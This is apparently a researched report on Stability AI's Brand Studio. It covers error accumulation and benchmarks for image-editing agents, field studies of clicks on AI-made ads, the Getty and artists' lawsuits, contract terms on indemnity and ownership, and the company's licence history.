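Suppose the designer checks every step and repeats it once if something is wrong. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens 1 per cent of the time, so the whole job succeeds in 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent, of cases. This is the best argument for Producer Mode's option to repeat single steps.

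The improvement assumes that the designer notices every fault and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Xu and colleagues measured a 43 per cent success rate for second attempts, which suggests the latter assumption is too optimistic.

| Assumption | Each step right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90% | 59% |
| One retry, every fault noticed | 99% | 95% |
| One retry, half the faults noticed | 94.5% | 75% |
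| One retry, every fault noticed, 43% of second attempts succeed | 94.3% | 75% |
| One retry, half the faults noticed, 43% of second attempts succeed | 92.2% | 66% |

Checking every step also takes time. At 20 seconds per check, the figure Chan and Allen use, 200 banners with one retry per step would need about 1,100 checks, or six hours. Checking only finished banners, and starting again whenever one was wrong, would take less than two hours, but the team would need about 339 complete runs to get 200 good banners and would pay for about 1,700 operations instead of 1,100. Since people cost more than images, a sensible compromise might be checking the riskiest step, probably the insertion, and then the final result.

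### Tests of image-production agents

An agent is a system in which a language model plans the work, calls image tools and checks the results. Published tests of such systems, and of the image models they rely on, show errors accumulating in the same way. *EdiVal-Agent* (2025) gave GPT-Image-1 one, two or three editing instructions at once. The share of pictures that met every instruction fell from 73 to 48 and then 29 per cent, although the model carried out about 70 per cent of the individual instructions in each case. An independent 70 per cent chance of success on each instruction would give 49 per cent for two instructions and 34 per cent for three, which accounts for most of the decline.

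Planning can help with complicated requests. Xu and colleagues examined GEMS, an agent that plans, rewrites prompts and checks its results, on GenEval 2, a test whose prompts each contain three to ten requirements. The underlying image model scored 30.4 with one picture, and 48.7 when the test's own scoring system chose the best of five. The reported score for GEMS was 63.5. Xu and colleagues could not run GEMS themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap, but they attribute at least 12 points to something other than picking the best attempt.

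On the original, simpler GenEval, most of the benefit disappeared. Repeated attempts with a checker achieved 63 to 90 per cent of the gain that GEMS reported, depending on the checker. Another agent, GenPilot, scored 0.696 after an elaborate search for better prompts, while repeating the original prompt with the same image model scored 0.818 and took an average of 2.3 pictures. Producer Mode is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for a banner with many requirements than for a sock on a plain background.

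According to *EditAgent* (2026), many editing agents do little more than repeat failed steps with the same tool. The paper's system can instead send a step to a specialised tool, such as one for removing objects or adjusting light. To test such choices, the researchers assembled 600 sets of alternative results covering 30 types of edit. Professional Photoshop editors labelled them without knowing which tool had made each result.

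*GoldiBench* (2026), a test of agents in professional editing, describes another fault in its subtitle, "Right Tools, Wrong Amount". An agent might correctly decide to warm the light on the platform, but warm it so much that the purple sock turns brown.

It can also be hard to tell which part of the system failed. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) scores each of its 300 tasks separately on whether the agent gathered the right information, whether it passed enough of that information to the image model, and whether the picture is correct. When a result is wrong, a Brand Studio customer could similarly read the plan and the prompts before blaming the image model.

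Automatic checkers cannot yet replace the brand manager. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a small model trained for GenEval-style prompts accepted 5 to 15 per cent of wrong pictures, while a general one accepted 40 to 70 per cent. Chan and Allen used an automatic judge that agreed with the human majority about 80 per cent of the time and often rejected pictures that people found acceptable. *EditAgent* attributes part of the problem to the fact that a typical judge receives only the original picture, the edited picture and the instruction. When given additional records, ordinary vision-language models judged edits better than models trained specially for the task.

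## What customers report and what field studies of AI-made advertising found

Almost all published praise for Brand Studio comes from Stability AI's own partners, and none of it includes a measured result. When researchers tested AI-made ads on real audiences, the ads often attracted at least as many clicks as human-made ones. But the researchers used other systems, and most of them counted clicks, which do not always lead to sales.

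### Huge and WPP

The agency Huge is the only customer Stability AI quotes in its launch announcement or on its product page, *Put your brand first*. Ez Blaine, Huge's chief creative officer, says most AI tools are "built for speed, not craft", whereas Stability AI's people "think like makers". Blaine also calls them flexible partners willing to go into the code and build something custom.

This is mainly praise for the company's staff. Core subscribers get the software, but not researchers who write custom code. Blaine does not say how many images Huge has made with Brand Studio, how many its clients used or what the work cost. Huge was creating Brand ID models with Stability AI when the product launched, so it should know the product well. However, a launch partner is unlikely to criticise the product in its announcement.

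The advertising group WPP, a partner of Stability AI and an investor in it, said it would connect Stability AI's image, video, 3D and audio models to WPP Open, the system its own staff use. WPP's chief technology officer, Stephan Pretorius, called the technology "groundbreaking". Stability AI also announced this on 5 March 2025, 13 months before Brand Studio launched, so his praise concerns the models and the planned cooperation. Neither company reported any results.

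Pretorius has praised a competitor just as enthusiastically. When Adobe (2026) expanded its own partnership with WPP in February, he said the two companies were "shattering the barriers between ideation and impact". A group with many clients has good reasons to work with several suppliers, and his statements don't help a buyer choose between them.

No independent hands-on review of Brand Studio has come to light, and The Decoder does not report trying the product in its launch coverage.

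### Customer stories with figures

In October 2025, before Brand Studio existed, Stability AI's *Customer Stories* listed three customers: the online marketplace Mercado Libre, the marketing software company HubSpot and the education company Stride. All three had built Stability AI's models into their own products. Stride made a reading app for schools, so only the other two stories concern marketing.

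The most impressive figure is in Stability AI's *Mercado Libre Achieves 25% Growth in Ad Click-through Rate*, which reports that people clicked on ads made with Mercado Libre's GenAds system 25 per cent more often than on "traditional ads". GenAds puts sellers' products in front of backgrounds from Stable Diffusion, using prompts written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and has produced more than 90,000 ads in seven countries. Stability AI does not explain which ads were the "traditional" ones. If they came from other sellers or promoted other products, the backgrounds may not be the reason for the difference.

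Stability AI reports that HubSpot's customers generated 300,000 images within four months, an average of 75,000 a month and well below the initial monthly cap of 120,000. It calls this "a 150 percent increase" over the cap, but that compares a four-month total with a one-month limit. Stability AI also mentions that more HubSpot customers bought two of its products together in the following year, but doesn't show that the images contributed to this.

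### Tests with live audiences

An impression is one display of an ad, and the click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. In a randomised test, chance determines who sees which ad, or who works with AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike.

The test closest to Brand Studio's use compared ads made by human experts, the same ads edited by AI, and ads created entirely by AI. Anindya Ghose of New York University and three co-authors ran the field test on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. *Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, an article by the software vendor Dataiads, reports 105,999 impressions. The human ads had a click-through rate of 3.73 per cent and the fully AI-made ones 4.44 per cent, which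 is 19 per cent higher, or about seven more clicks per 1,000 impressions.

The edited ads did no better than the originals. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* attributes this to the existing design, which limited what the AI could do. The Decoder reports that consumers found the edited ads less realistic, and that the best results came when AI redesigned the product's packaging too.

That is awkward for a service built on brand consistency. The sock company can't let the model redesign its sock, and much of what Brand Studio offers, such as inpainting and product insertion, resembles the editing that brought no gain. A Brand ID model creates a new picture but has to follow an existing style, so the results do not show which of the two groups its pictures would resemble.

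Neither NYU Stern nor The Decoder explains how the test assigned ads to viewers. Advertising platforms often choose an audience for each ad automatically, so one version may reach people who click more.

In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura describe a system that does have to respect a brand. An image model generates candidates, one neural network predicts how well each will perform, and another predicts whether the company would accept it as suitable for the brand. They tried the system in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, where AI made background pictures of nature. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives these average click-through rates:

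| | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.98% |
| AI pictures chosen only for their looks | 0.78% |
| Professional human designer | 0.65% |

The full system performed about 50 per cent better than the designer. In a second test 18 months later, the rates were 3.38 per cent for AI and 3.24 per cent for the company's current human-made campaign, so the lead had shrunk to about 4 per cent. These results come from one company and very few designers. They suggest that most of the benefit came from using response data to choose among the pictures, since the AI pictures chosen for their looks had a much smaller lead. Stability AI does not say in its launch announcement that Brand Studio learns from clicks.

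Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,310 participants to work with either a human partner or an AI agent. The teams produced 11,138 ads for a think tank. In a field test on the social network X, with 4.9 million impressions, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. The result applies more to ordinary users than to experienced designers, because the participants were not a professional agency like Huge.

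Two further experiments are less relevant to still images. MIT IDE's *Personalized AI Video Ads* describes a test with an Indian retailer's customers on WhatsApp. Videos in which an AI-generated presenter addressed each customer individually got 9.4 per cent more clicks than personalised images, but only 6.5 per cent more than a video that was the same for everyone, so part of the advantage over images probably comes from using video.

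In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) studied advertising text at Meta, where most of them work. A language model produced 40 refined versions of 10 human-written texts, guided by a ranking model trained on earlier experiments. The live test first showed all 50 texts equally often, then showed the better performers more. The best AI version got 45.1 per cent more engagement than the best human one, and the leads in two further experiments were 46.7 and 36.2 per cent.

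The comparison gave AI an advantage, since it had 40 chances to produce a winner and the human writers had 10. The top six texts were all AI versions, but that would happen by chance about 24 per cent of the time if all 50 texts were equally good. The size of the lead in three experiments is better evidence.

The text that the ranking model placed first came 43rd out of 50, but the model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one. Such predictions can help image teams draw up a shortlist, but a sock company with 200 consistent pictures still has to show them to customers to find out which ones work.

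### Comparisons of existing campaigns

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Taboola, a company that places ads on news websites. In July 2023, Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. The data cover 305,121 ads and more than 16 billion impressions over about ten weeks. Advertisers chose when to use the tool, so AI images were not randomly assigned.

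To make the comparison fairer, Exner and colleagues looked for groups of ads that an advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers. The raw click-through rate was 0.76 per cent for AI images and 0.65 per cent for human-made ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared ads only within these groups. After accounting for other features of the ads, they estimated that AI images reduced the odds of a click by about 4 per cent, with a margin of error from 13 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher. The raw rate was presumably higher for AI images because they were more common in campaigns that attracted more clicks anyway.

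A later version of the study reached the same overall conclusion, according to BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns*.

The Taboola data cover many advertisers and products, so they represent everyday advertising better than a single campaign does, but they are weaker evidence of cause and effect. An advertiser might keep an AI image only if it looks better than usual, and Taboola's software may show AI-made ads and other ads to different people. The researchers found no significant difference in average daily impressions between the two, which makes the second problem less worrying but does not rule it out.

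Exner and colleagues also found that, among ads meant to sell something, AI images had no significant effect on the share of clicks that led to a sale. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### When viewers suspect or know that AI made an ad

Exner and colleagues asked five people to rate each image on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". The raters were often wrong. They thought about a quarter of the human images were likely or definitely AI-made, and they failed to recognise 59 per cent of the AI images. The click-through rates, before any adjustment, were:

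| | Raters suspected AI | Raters did not suspect AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI image | 0.62% | 0.79% |
| Human image | 0.55% | 0.67% |

After adjustment, an AI image that looked definitely human-made had about 33 per cent higher odds of a click than a human-made image with the same rating. For images that looked definitely AI-made, the odds were about 21 per cent lower. The AI images that passed as human-made may simply have been better pictures, since the features the researchers adjusted for, such as sharpness and colour, probably don't cover everything that makes a picture appealing.

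Strong and warm colours made raters more likely to suspect AI, while large faces and a high aesthetic score made them less likely to. A sock campaign in warm evening light, with no faces, might therefore look AI-made even if a photographer took the pictures. Newer models reduce suspicion only a little. When Exner and colleagues recreated 48 of the AI images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average rating was still close to "not sure".

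In the test by Ghose and co-authors, disclosing the use of AI reduced the click-through rate by 31.5 per cent. The Decoder says the comparison was with human-made ads that had no label. On that basis, labelled ads would have had a rate of about 2.6 per cent, compared with 4.44 per cent for AI-made ads without a label. The experiments also showed that people rated the same image lower when they knew AI had made it, so the label matters as well as the quality of the picture.

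*AI Ads Are Good Enough*, a report by the market research company Ipsos, found that 79 per cent of people think companies should have to disclose their use of AI. Ipsos and two Syracuse University faculty members showed 20 video ads for ten brands to 3,000 Americans. Only 25 per cent of those who saw an AI ad were at least somewhat confident that AI had made it.

The human ads scored 14 per cent higher than the AI ads on Ipsos's measure of short-term sales impact and 17 per cent higher on its measure of long-term brand health. Both scores are predictions from survey responses. The study did not count purchases, though the title of Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) suggests that it measured sales. The university also notes that the human ads dated from before 2021, to ensure they involved no AI tools, so some viewers may have remembered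 them.

The AI ads in Ipsos's test had little human help. Google's Gemini worked out a brief from each original ad and turned it into a list of shots, and OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the video. People stepped in only to repeat the process when the result was not good enough to test. Brand Studio's customers would choose the idea and correct the pictures themselves, so the test probably understates what they could achieve. AI did best with direct ads about a product and worst with emotional ones, and a picture of a sock on a beach is closer to a direct product ad.

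### Whether AI makes brands look alike

If many companies use the same few image models, their advertising may start to look the same. Benjamin Hiorns argues in Creativepool's *Can AI Make Your Brand Look Professional* that a polished look used to set a company apart because it took money and skill. Now that AI makes it cheap, a company can look professional without being distinctive.

Hiorns cites a 2026 survey by the World Federation of Advertisers and the events company LIONS, in which 58 per cent of more than 160 senior marketers feared a "sea of creative sameness". The survey measured how common this worry is among people who buy advertising. To find out whether ads have become more alike, researchers would have to compare large samples from before and after companies adopted AI.

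Ipsos offers a supporting anecdote about Carrie Riby, one of the Syracuse academics, who asks students to advertise themselves with AI. By the fifth presentation, the results had started to look alike, even with good prompts and reference photos. Ads that look alike could also draw less attention to a company, since Ipsos says ads that break the conventions of their category are over 20 per cent more likely to make people notice the brand.

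Stability AI replies that general models are at fault, and Gnibus presents a model trained on the brand as the remedy. The argument is plausible, since such a model is trained on pictures that competitors don't have. But the Stable Socks demonstration does not compare its pictures with those of other sock brands.

Images can also be consistent without being distinctive. If the sock company's photographs already look like everyone else's, with a white table, soft light and a folded pair of socks, a model trained on them will reliably reproduce that look. A brand gets distinctive results only if someone first makes distinctive pictures to train the model on.

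The closest thing to a test of the reply is a study by Reisenbichler, Heitmann, Jansen and Schweidel, which the *Journal of Marketing* accepted in 2025. The University of Hamburg reports that image models trained for advertising goals, such as attention or interest in buying, often produced more effective ads than traditional methods and could also strengthen a brand's personality. *Automated Alignment* (2024), apparently an earlier version, says the generated pictures could outperform a brand's own marketing content. The ARF, an advertising research organisation, summarises a similar working paper in which the models learned from the ads consumers had rated most effective, and says that combining people and AI kept the brand's distinctive positioning.

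This is encouraging for Stability AI but does not settle the question, because a picture can convey that a brand is rugged or sincere and still look like the work of a rugged competitor. Researchers could test this directly by training one model for each of ten sock companies, giving all ten models the same brief, removing the logos and asking people which company each picture belongs to. They would then repeat the test with a general model given each company's reference images. No published experiment of this kind is known.

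### Why the results do not carry over to sales or savings

None of these studies used Brand Studio or a Brand ID model. Taboola's tool ran on Stable Diffusion 2, which is several versions old, and Daviet and Nishimura's system used click data to help choose pictures. A different model with a different way of choosing pictures could do better or worse.

Even a reliable increase in clicks may be worth little. Suppose the sock company's ads get a million impressions a month and Brand Studio raises the click-through rate from 3.73 to 4.44 per cent, as in the Google test. The company would get 7,100 more clicks a month. If 2 per cent of them lead to an order and each order earns $5 before advertising costs, it would gain $710. Brand Studio is listed on the AWS marketplace at $15,000 a month, though that may be only a placeholder. The company would need about 21 million impressions a month to cover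 that price. If the result were closer to that of Exner and colleagues, the company would gain nothing.

The company might still save money on photography. Exner and colleagues describe AI images as much cheaper to create, but they cite other research for this and did not measure costs. Their advertisers also got the tool for free. To work out whether Brand Studio saves money, the company would have to compare the cost of the contract, the weeks of preparation and the time people spend checking the socks in the images with the cost of the photo shoots it no longer needs. It may still need some shoots, because a Brand ID model for next year's sock requires photographs of it.

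Most of the studies also compare AI with human work, but a company considering Brand Studio could also choose Firefly or a general model with good reference images. Those might bring the same clicks and most of the same savings for much less money.

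## What court rulings and contract terms mean for brands

Under Stability AI's standard terms, a company that publishes a Brand Studio image bears most of the legal risk. Enterprise customers may be able to negotiate some protection, but Stability AI has not published what that protection would cover. None of the three main lawsuits over Stable Diffusion is known to have produced a ruling on whether Stability AI trained the model lawfully.

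The sock company has three separate questions to consider:

1. Was it lawful to train the model on other people's pictures?
2. Does a particular picture, such as the sock on the railway platform, infringe someone's rights?
3. Can the sock company own copyright in that picture and stop a competitor from copying it?

Whether a model was trained lawfully, whether its images infringe anyone's rights, and whether others may copy those images are separate legal questions. A lawfully trained model can still draw another company's logo, and a picture that infringes nobody's rights may be free for anyone to copy.

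### Getty Images v Stability AI in the UK

Getty Images, a large stock photography company, sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. It claimed infringement of its copyright, trade marks and rights in its picture database. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped much of its case. It accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, a law firm's summary. It also abandoned its copyright claims over the pictures the model produces. The High Court therefore did not decide whether the training was lawful or whether any generated picture infringed copyright.

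The remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Under UK law, a business can infringe copyright by importing, possessing or dealing in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the trained model was such a copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025). She reasoned that training changes the model's weights, but the finished model does not store the photographs. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), she also wrote that Getty might have a case in the country where the training took place.

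Getty did win on trade marks, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermarks into new pictures. The law firm CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* calls this a narrow success, limited to versions 1 and 2 of the model. Stable Diffusion has since reached version 3.5, so the finding probably has little direct bearing on pictures made today.

In December 2025, the judge in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal the copyright ruling. Tobitt (2025) reported that the judge thought the meaning of "infringing copy" had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. She refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks, so the company would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright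 claim*.

The judge also wanted the court order to make clear that she had not ruled on the training claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Stability AI's victory therefore does not establish that companies may train on copyrighted photographs in the UK.

The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published the week of the hearing. No judgment is known as of early December.

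If Getty wins its appeal, the effect on Brand Studio's customers may depend on where the model runs. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. Most Brand Studio customers use a website, and, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), Stability AI processes data outside the UK. A British company that hosts the tools on its own servers might have a copy of the model in the country. Because the law also covers possession, such a company has more reason to follow the appeal.

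### Getty and the artists in California

Getty's American case concerns the training itself. Getty filed it in the Northern District of California on 14 August 2025 and alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs. Stability AI asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Trina Thompson refused most of that request on 23 April 2026 (*Judge Thompson order re MTD in Getty Images v. Stability AI*, 2026).

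Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that Getty can continue with its claims of copyright infringement, trade mark infringement, unfair competition and trade mark dilution. Dilution means weakening a famous mark, for example by attaching it to poor pictures. At this stage, a judge considers only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim, so Judge Thompson did not decide whether Stability AI had infringed anything.

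She dismissed one claim, that distorted watermarks were false copyright information. The law requires intent to enable or conceal infringement, and Getty's own complaint seemed to describe the watermarks as accidental by-products of training. Getty may amend this claim, according to *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits.

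The case will probably take a long time. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the court gave the parties until 19 October 2026 to try private mediation. It set 13 July 2027 for arguments on deciding the case without a trial, and 18 January 2028 for the start of any trial. No settlement is known.

In an older case, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. They hope it will become a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people in the same position. The claims cover Stable Diffusion and DreamStudio, Stability AI's first image software, according to BakerHostetler's *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

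In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the arguments that the model is an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works to proceed. According to the law journal NYU JIPEL, he noted that both arguments depend on whether the model contains the works in some form. Mrs Justice Smith later decided a similar point in Stability AI's favour, but an American court will apply different law to different evidence and may disagree.

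Judge Orrick mostly granted Sarah Andersen's request to postpone a hearing in her copyright lawsuit against AI companies, moving it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). At the hearing, he is due to consider whether to decide the case without a trial and whether it can become a class action.

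Evox Productions, which photographs cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

All these plaintiffs are suing AI companies, not the companies' customers. If Stability AI lost or settled, its customers' most immediate problem might be losing access to a model, because a court could restrict its use or Stability AI could agree to withdraw it. Any Brand ID model built as a LoRA on that model would become useless too, because a LoRA works only with the base model it was trained for.

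### Checking a picture before publication

A picture can infringe copyright if it copies a substantial part of someone else's work. The sock company could not safely rely on its designer never having seen the original, because the model's training data may have included it. A reverse image search before publication would catch some close copies.

Logos are easier to check for, because a reviewer can look for them in the background, on clothes and on packaging. An error in the product could also cause trouble, since a sock with three stripes instead of two may look too much like an Adidas product. LexBlog's *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI to Proceed* (2026) warns that knowing about trade marks in AI-made pictures and failing to deal with them may strengthen the trade mark owner's case. The warning is mainly for AI developers, but advertisers should also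 act on any such problem they notice.

Stability AI's terms of 30 September 2026 make customers solely responsible for the legality of their images. Customers also promise that generating an image will not violate anyone's rights, which is hard to guarantee without knowing which pictures Stability AI, Google or ByteDance used for training.

The terms also require customers to have all the necessary rights to the pictures they upload. The archive a brand uses to train a Brand ID model often includes work by freelance photographers. If a photographer licensed a picture to the sock company for one catalogue, the licence may not cover training a model. The September terms apply the customer's promises to LoRAs and everything made with them, so one unlicensed photograph in the training set could cause problems for a whole campaign. Brands also need to check their contracts with the people in the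 photographs.

Customers may not present a generated image as human-made or knowingly remove a mark that Stability AI has added to identify it as AI-generated. A brand worried about how AI labels affect clicks therefore can't edit such a mark out.

### Who owns the picture

Stability AI gives customers "all of our right, title, and interest (if any)" in their images, provided they comply with the terms. The company promises not to claim the images for itself, but the words "if any" matter because it cannot create a copyright that the law does not recognise. It also warns that other users may get similar images, to which the customer has no rights.

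*AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Copyright Office does not register works made purely by AI, and that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to this position, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court left the position in place without ruling on it.

Many Brand Studio images would involve some human work. A designer might sketch a flipper for Precision Inpainting, combine several pictures in Photoshop or repaint the logo by hand. Copyright may protect these contributions, but it is hard to predict how much human work a particular picture needs to qualify, or how much of the picture the copyright would cover. It would make sense to keep the sketches, layers and intermediate versions as evidence of what people did.

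UK law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create a computer-generated work as its author. It is unclear how this rule applies to an image generated from a written prompt, so a British company cannot safely rely on it.

Weak copyright may not matter much for most advertisements. The sock company could still use its trade marks against a competitor that copied the logo, and it would keep any copyright it holds in its original photographs. But the competitor might be free to reuse the beach behind the sock. The problem is more serious for images a brand intends to keep for years, such as a mascot or a packaging design, so it may be safer to have a person create the originals of those.

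### What Stability AI may do with customers' material

Customers keep whatever rights they have in the images they upload, but Stability AI may train its models on both uploaded and generated images unless the user opts out. According to Stability AI's privacy help page, which predates the current terms, Brand Studio users can opt out by switching off "Training: Improve the Model for Everyone" in their account settings. The sock company should do this before uploading an unreleased design.

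The setting to opt out of training is under "User Preferences", and neither the help page nor the terms explain whether an administrator can change it for a whole team. If not, each designer has to opt out individually. It is also unclear whether opting out affects material that Stability AI has already used. The opt-out covers training on inputs and outputs, but the terms separately allow the company to use comments and notes to improve its services. The opt-out therefore might not cover a brand manager's remarks about next year's range.

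Brand Studio also uses other companies' models. Stability AI states on the help page that none of the three companies involved in AI Enhance Prompt, the feature that rewrites prompts, may train on customers' prompts, though Mistral AI may keep them for 30 days. It makes no similar statement there or in its terms about the pictures that Brand Studio sends to Google's or ByteDance's models. Customers also agree to follow the outside companies' terms, even when the software chooses the model.

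The terms also do not specify whether a customer owns its trained model (a LoRA) or can take it elsewhere. They treat the data in a LoRA as the customer's content and make the customer responsible for the LoRA, but Stability AI may remove it at any time without notice. A customer that shares a LoRA grants Stability AI and the LoRA's users irrevocable licences. The terms do not define sharing, so a company should ask whether it includes giving colleagues access in a shared workspace.

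A company that leaves Brand Studio may also find it hard to train another model on the images it made there. The terms prohibit customers from using those images to train a model that competes with Stability AI's, or with an outside supplier's if that supplier's model made the image. It is debatable whether a company's private model of its own products would count as competing.

### Who pays if someone sues

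An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Under the standard terms, the customer gives one to Stability AI and gets none in return. If someone sued Stability AI over a picture the sock company had made, Stability AI could ask the sock company to pay, even if the fault lay in the model. Mills writes that, after the UK trade mark ruling, model providers cannot shift their liability to users, but this concerns what a provider owes the trade mark owner. The provider may still try to recover the money from its customer under the contract.

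Stability AI also limits its liability to a customer to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous six months, whichever is greater. For a Core subscriber, that is $300, which would cover little legal work. The July 2025 terms had the same limit but also excluded liability for direct losses, so the current terms are slightly better for customers.

Enterprise customers can sign a separate agreement, which overrides the standard terms. Stability AI listed indemnification as a built-in feature when it announced Stability AI Solutions, its earlier custom service for large companies. That suggests Brand Studio's enterprise customers could get it too. But the company does not list indemnification among the enterprise features on its plans page, so customers should not assume that their contract includes it.

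These public documents also don't make clear whether an enterprise indemnity would cover images that outside models generate through Curated Model Routing. Stability AI may be reluctant to cover images from Nano Banana or Seedream because it did not train those models. Adobe, for example, indemnifies customers for images from its own models and refers them to its partners' terms for the rest. Google or ByteDance might protect Stability AI as their direct customer, but the terms do not extend any such protection to Brand Studio's users.

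A single picture can also involve several models. Suppose Nano Banana generates the railway platform, a Brand ID model adds the sock and Stable Diffusion extends the scene. If a photographer then complains about the platform, an indemnity for Stability AI's own models might not help. Before signing, the sock company would need written answers to at least these questions:

- Which models does the indemnity cover, and does it change when Stability AI adds or replaces one?
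- Does it cover trade mark claims as well as copyright claims?
- Does it still apply after the customer edits the image or adds its own training photographs?
- What is the maximum Stability AI would pay, and does it have insurance for such claims?
- Will Brand Studio record which models contributed to each image?

If the indemnity excludes outside models, a brand can turn off routing and use only the covered models, though it would lose access to some of the best models on the platform. Insurance matters because an indemnity is worth little if the company providing it cannot pay.

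## What licences, model releases and funding show about the move away from open source

Stability AI did not turn away from open source when it launched Brand Studio in April 2026. It had charged businesses for using its newer models since December 2023, and about six weeks after the launch it released three audio models that anyone can download. Its record on image generators is weaker, since the newest one it is known to have released for download is still Stable Diffusion 3.5, from October 2024.

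### Licences from 2022 to 2024

Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which let businesses of any size use the model commercially for free. The licence forbade certain uses, such as harming minors or giving medical advice. Those limits would have affected few advertisers, but they meant that the model had open weights without being open source in the strict sense.

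Stability AI was more open with some of its software. In May 2023, the journalist Weatherbed reported that the company was releasing StableStudio, an open-source version of DreamStudio with a new plug-in system. Stability AI is not known to have released Brand Studio's code as open source.

Stability AI introduced paid licences in December 2023, while it was in financial trouble. VentureBeat's *How is Stability AI going to make money?* describes them as an attempt to standardise the commercial use of its models. Personal use and research stayed free. Creators, developers and start-ups paid $20 a month, and larger companies negotiated a price. According to The Decoder, the $20 membership was only for firms with less than $1 million in annual revenue, less than $1 million in institutional funding and fewer than a million active users.

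Mostaque promised that the company would still publish its models with code and weights, and Stability AI wrote that its "ethos remains unchanged". But the licences had become much stricter. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Stability AI Non-Commercial Research Community License Agreement* (2023), an entry in a database of software licences, classes a licence dated 6 December as "Proprietary Free", so the model cost nothing but was not open source. More than two years before Brand Studio existed, ETCentric's *Stability AI Is Offering Paid Membership for Commercial Users* (2023) reported that people were arguing on Reddit and elsewhere about whether a scheme with fees could count as open source.

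Stability AI relaxed its licence terms in July 2024, after its latest image model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, was badly received. In its *License Update*, the company admitted that the model had disappointed users and that its commercial licence had caused "confusion and concern". The new Community License made commercial use free for anyone with annual revenue of up to $1 million, including freelance designers who had been paying $240 a year. It set no limit on the number of images, and the company promised never to ask users who followed the rules to delete their images or fine-tuned models.

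A company loses its free licence when its revenue passes the limit. If the sock company has fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own computers and its revenue grows from $900,000 to $1.1 million, its free licence ends, even if none of the extra money came from AI images. Under the licence text reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, the revenue of affiliated companies also counts, and Stability AI grants paid licences at its "sole discretion", so it could refuse. Stability AI's *Select a license* says that turning away an enterprise customer would not fit the company's goals, but this statement of intent does not give the sock company a right to a licence.

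### Releases since October 2024

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3.5 in three versions under its Community License. According to the company's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, Large has 8.1 billion parameters, Medium has 2.5 billion, and Large Turbo needs only four denoising steps. Excluding the text encoders, Medium needs 9.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have.

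Stability AI designed the Stable Diffusion 3.5 models for other people to adapt. It changed the architecture to make training more stable and fine-tuning simpler, but accepted that the same prompt may give more varied pictures with different seeds. The company says this variation is intentional because it preserves a wider range of styles. This makes Stable Diffusion 3.5 reasonable for a brand to fine-tune but a poor choice without fine-tuning, since the purple sock would vary even more from picture to picture.

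The table shows the main changes of licence and a selection of the models Stability AI has offered for download.

| Date | Licence or release | Type of model | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | First Stable Diffusion | Images | Free, with some uses forbidden |
| December 2023 | Paid membership | Several | $20 a month or a negotiated price |
| July 2024 | Community License | Several | Free up to $1 million in annual revenue |
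| August 2024 | Stable Fast 3D | 3D objects | Free up to $1 million |
| October 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Images | Free up to $1 million |
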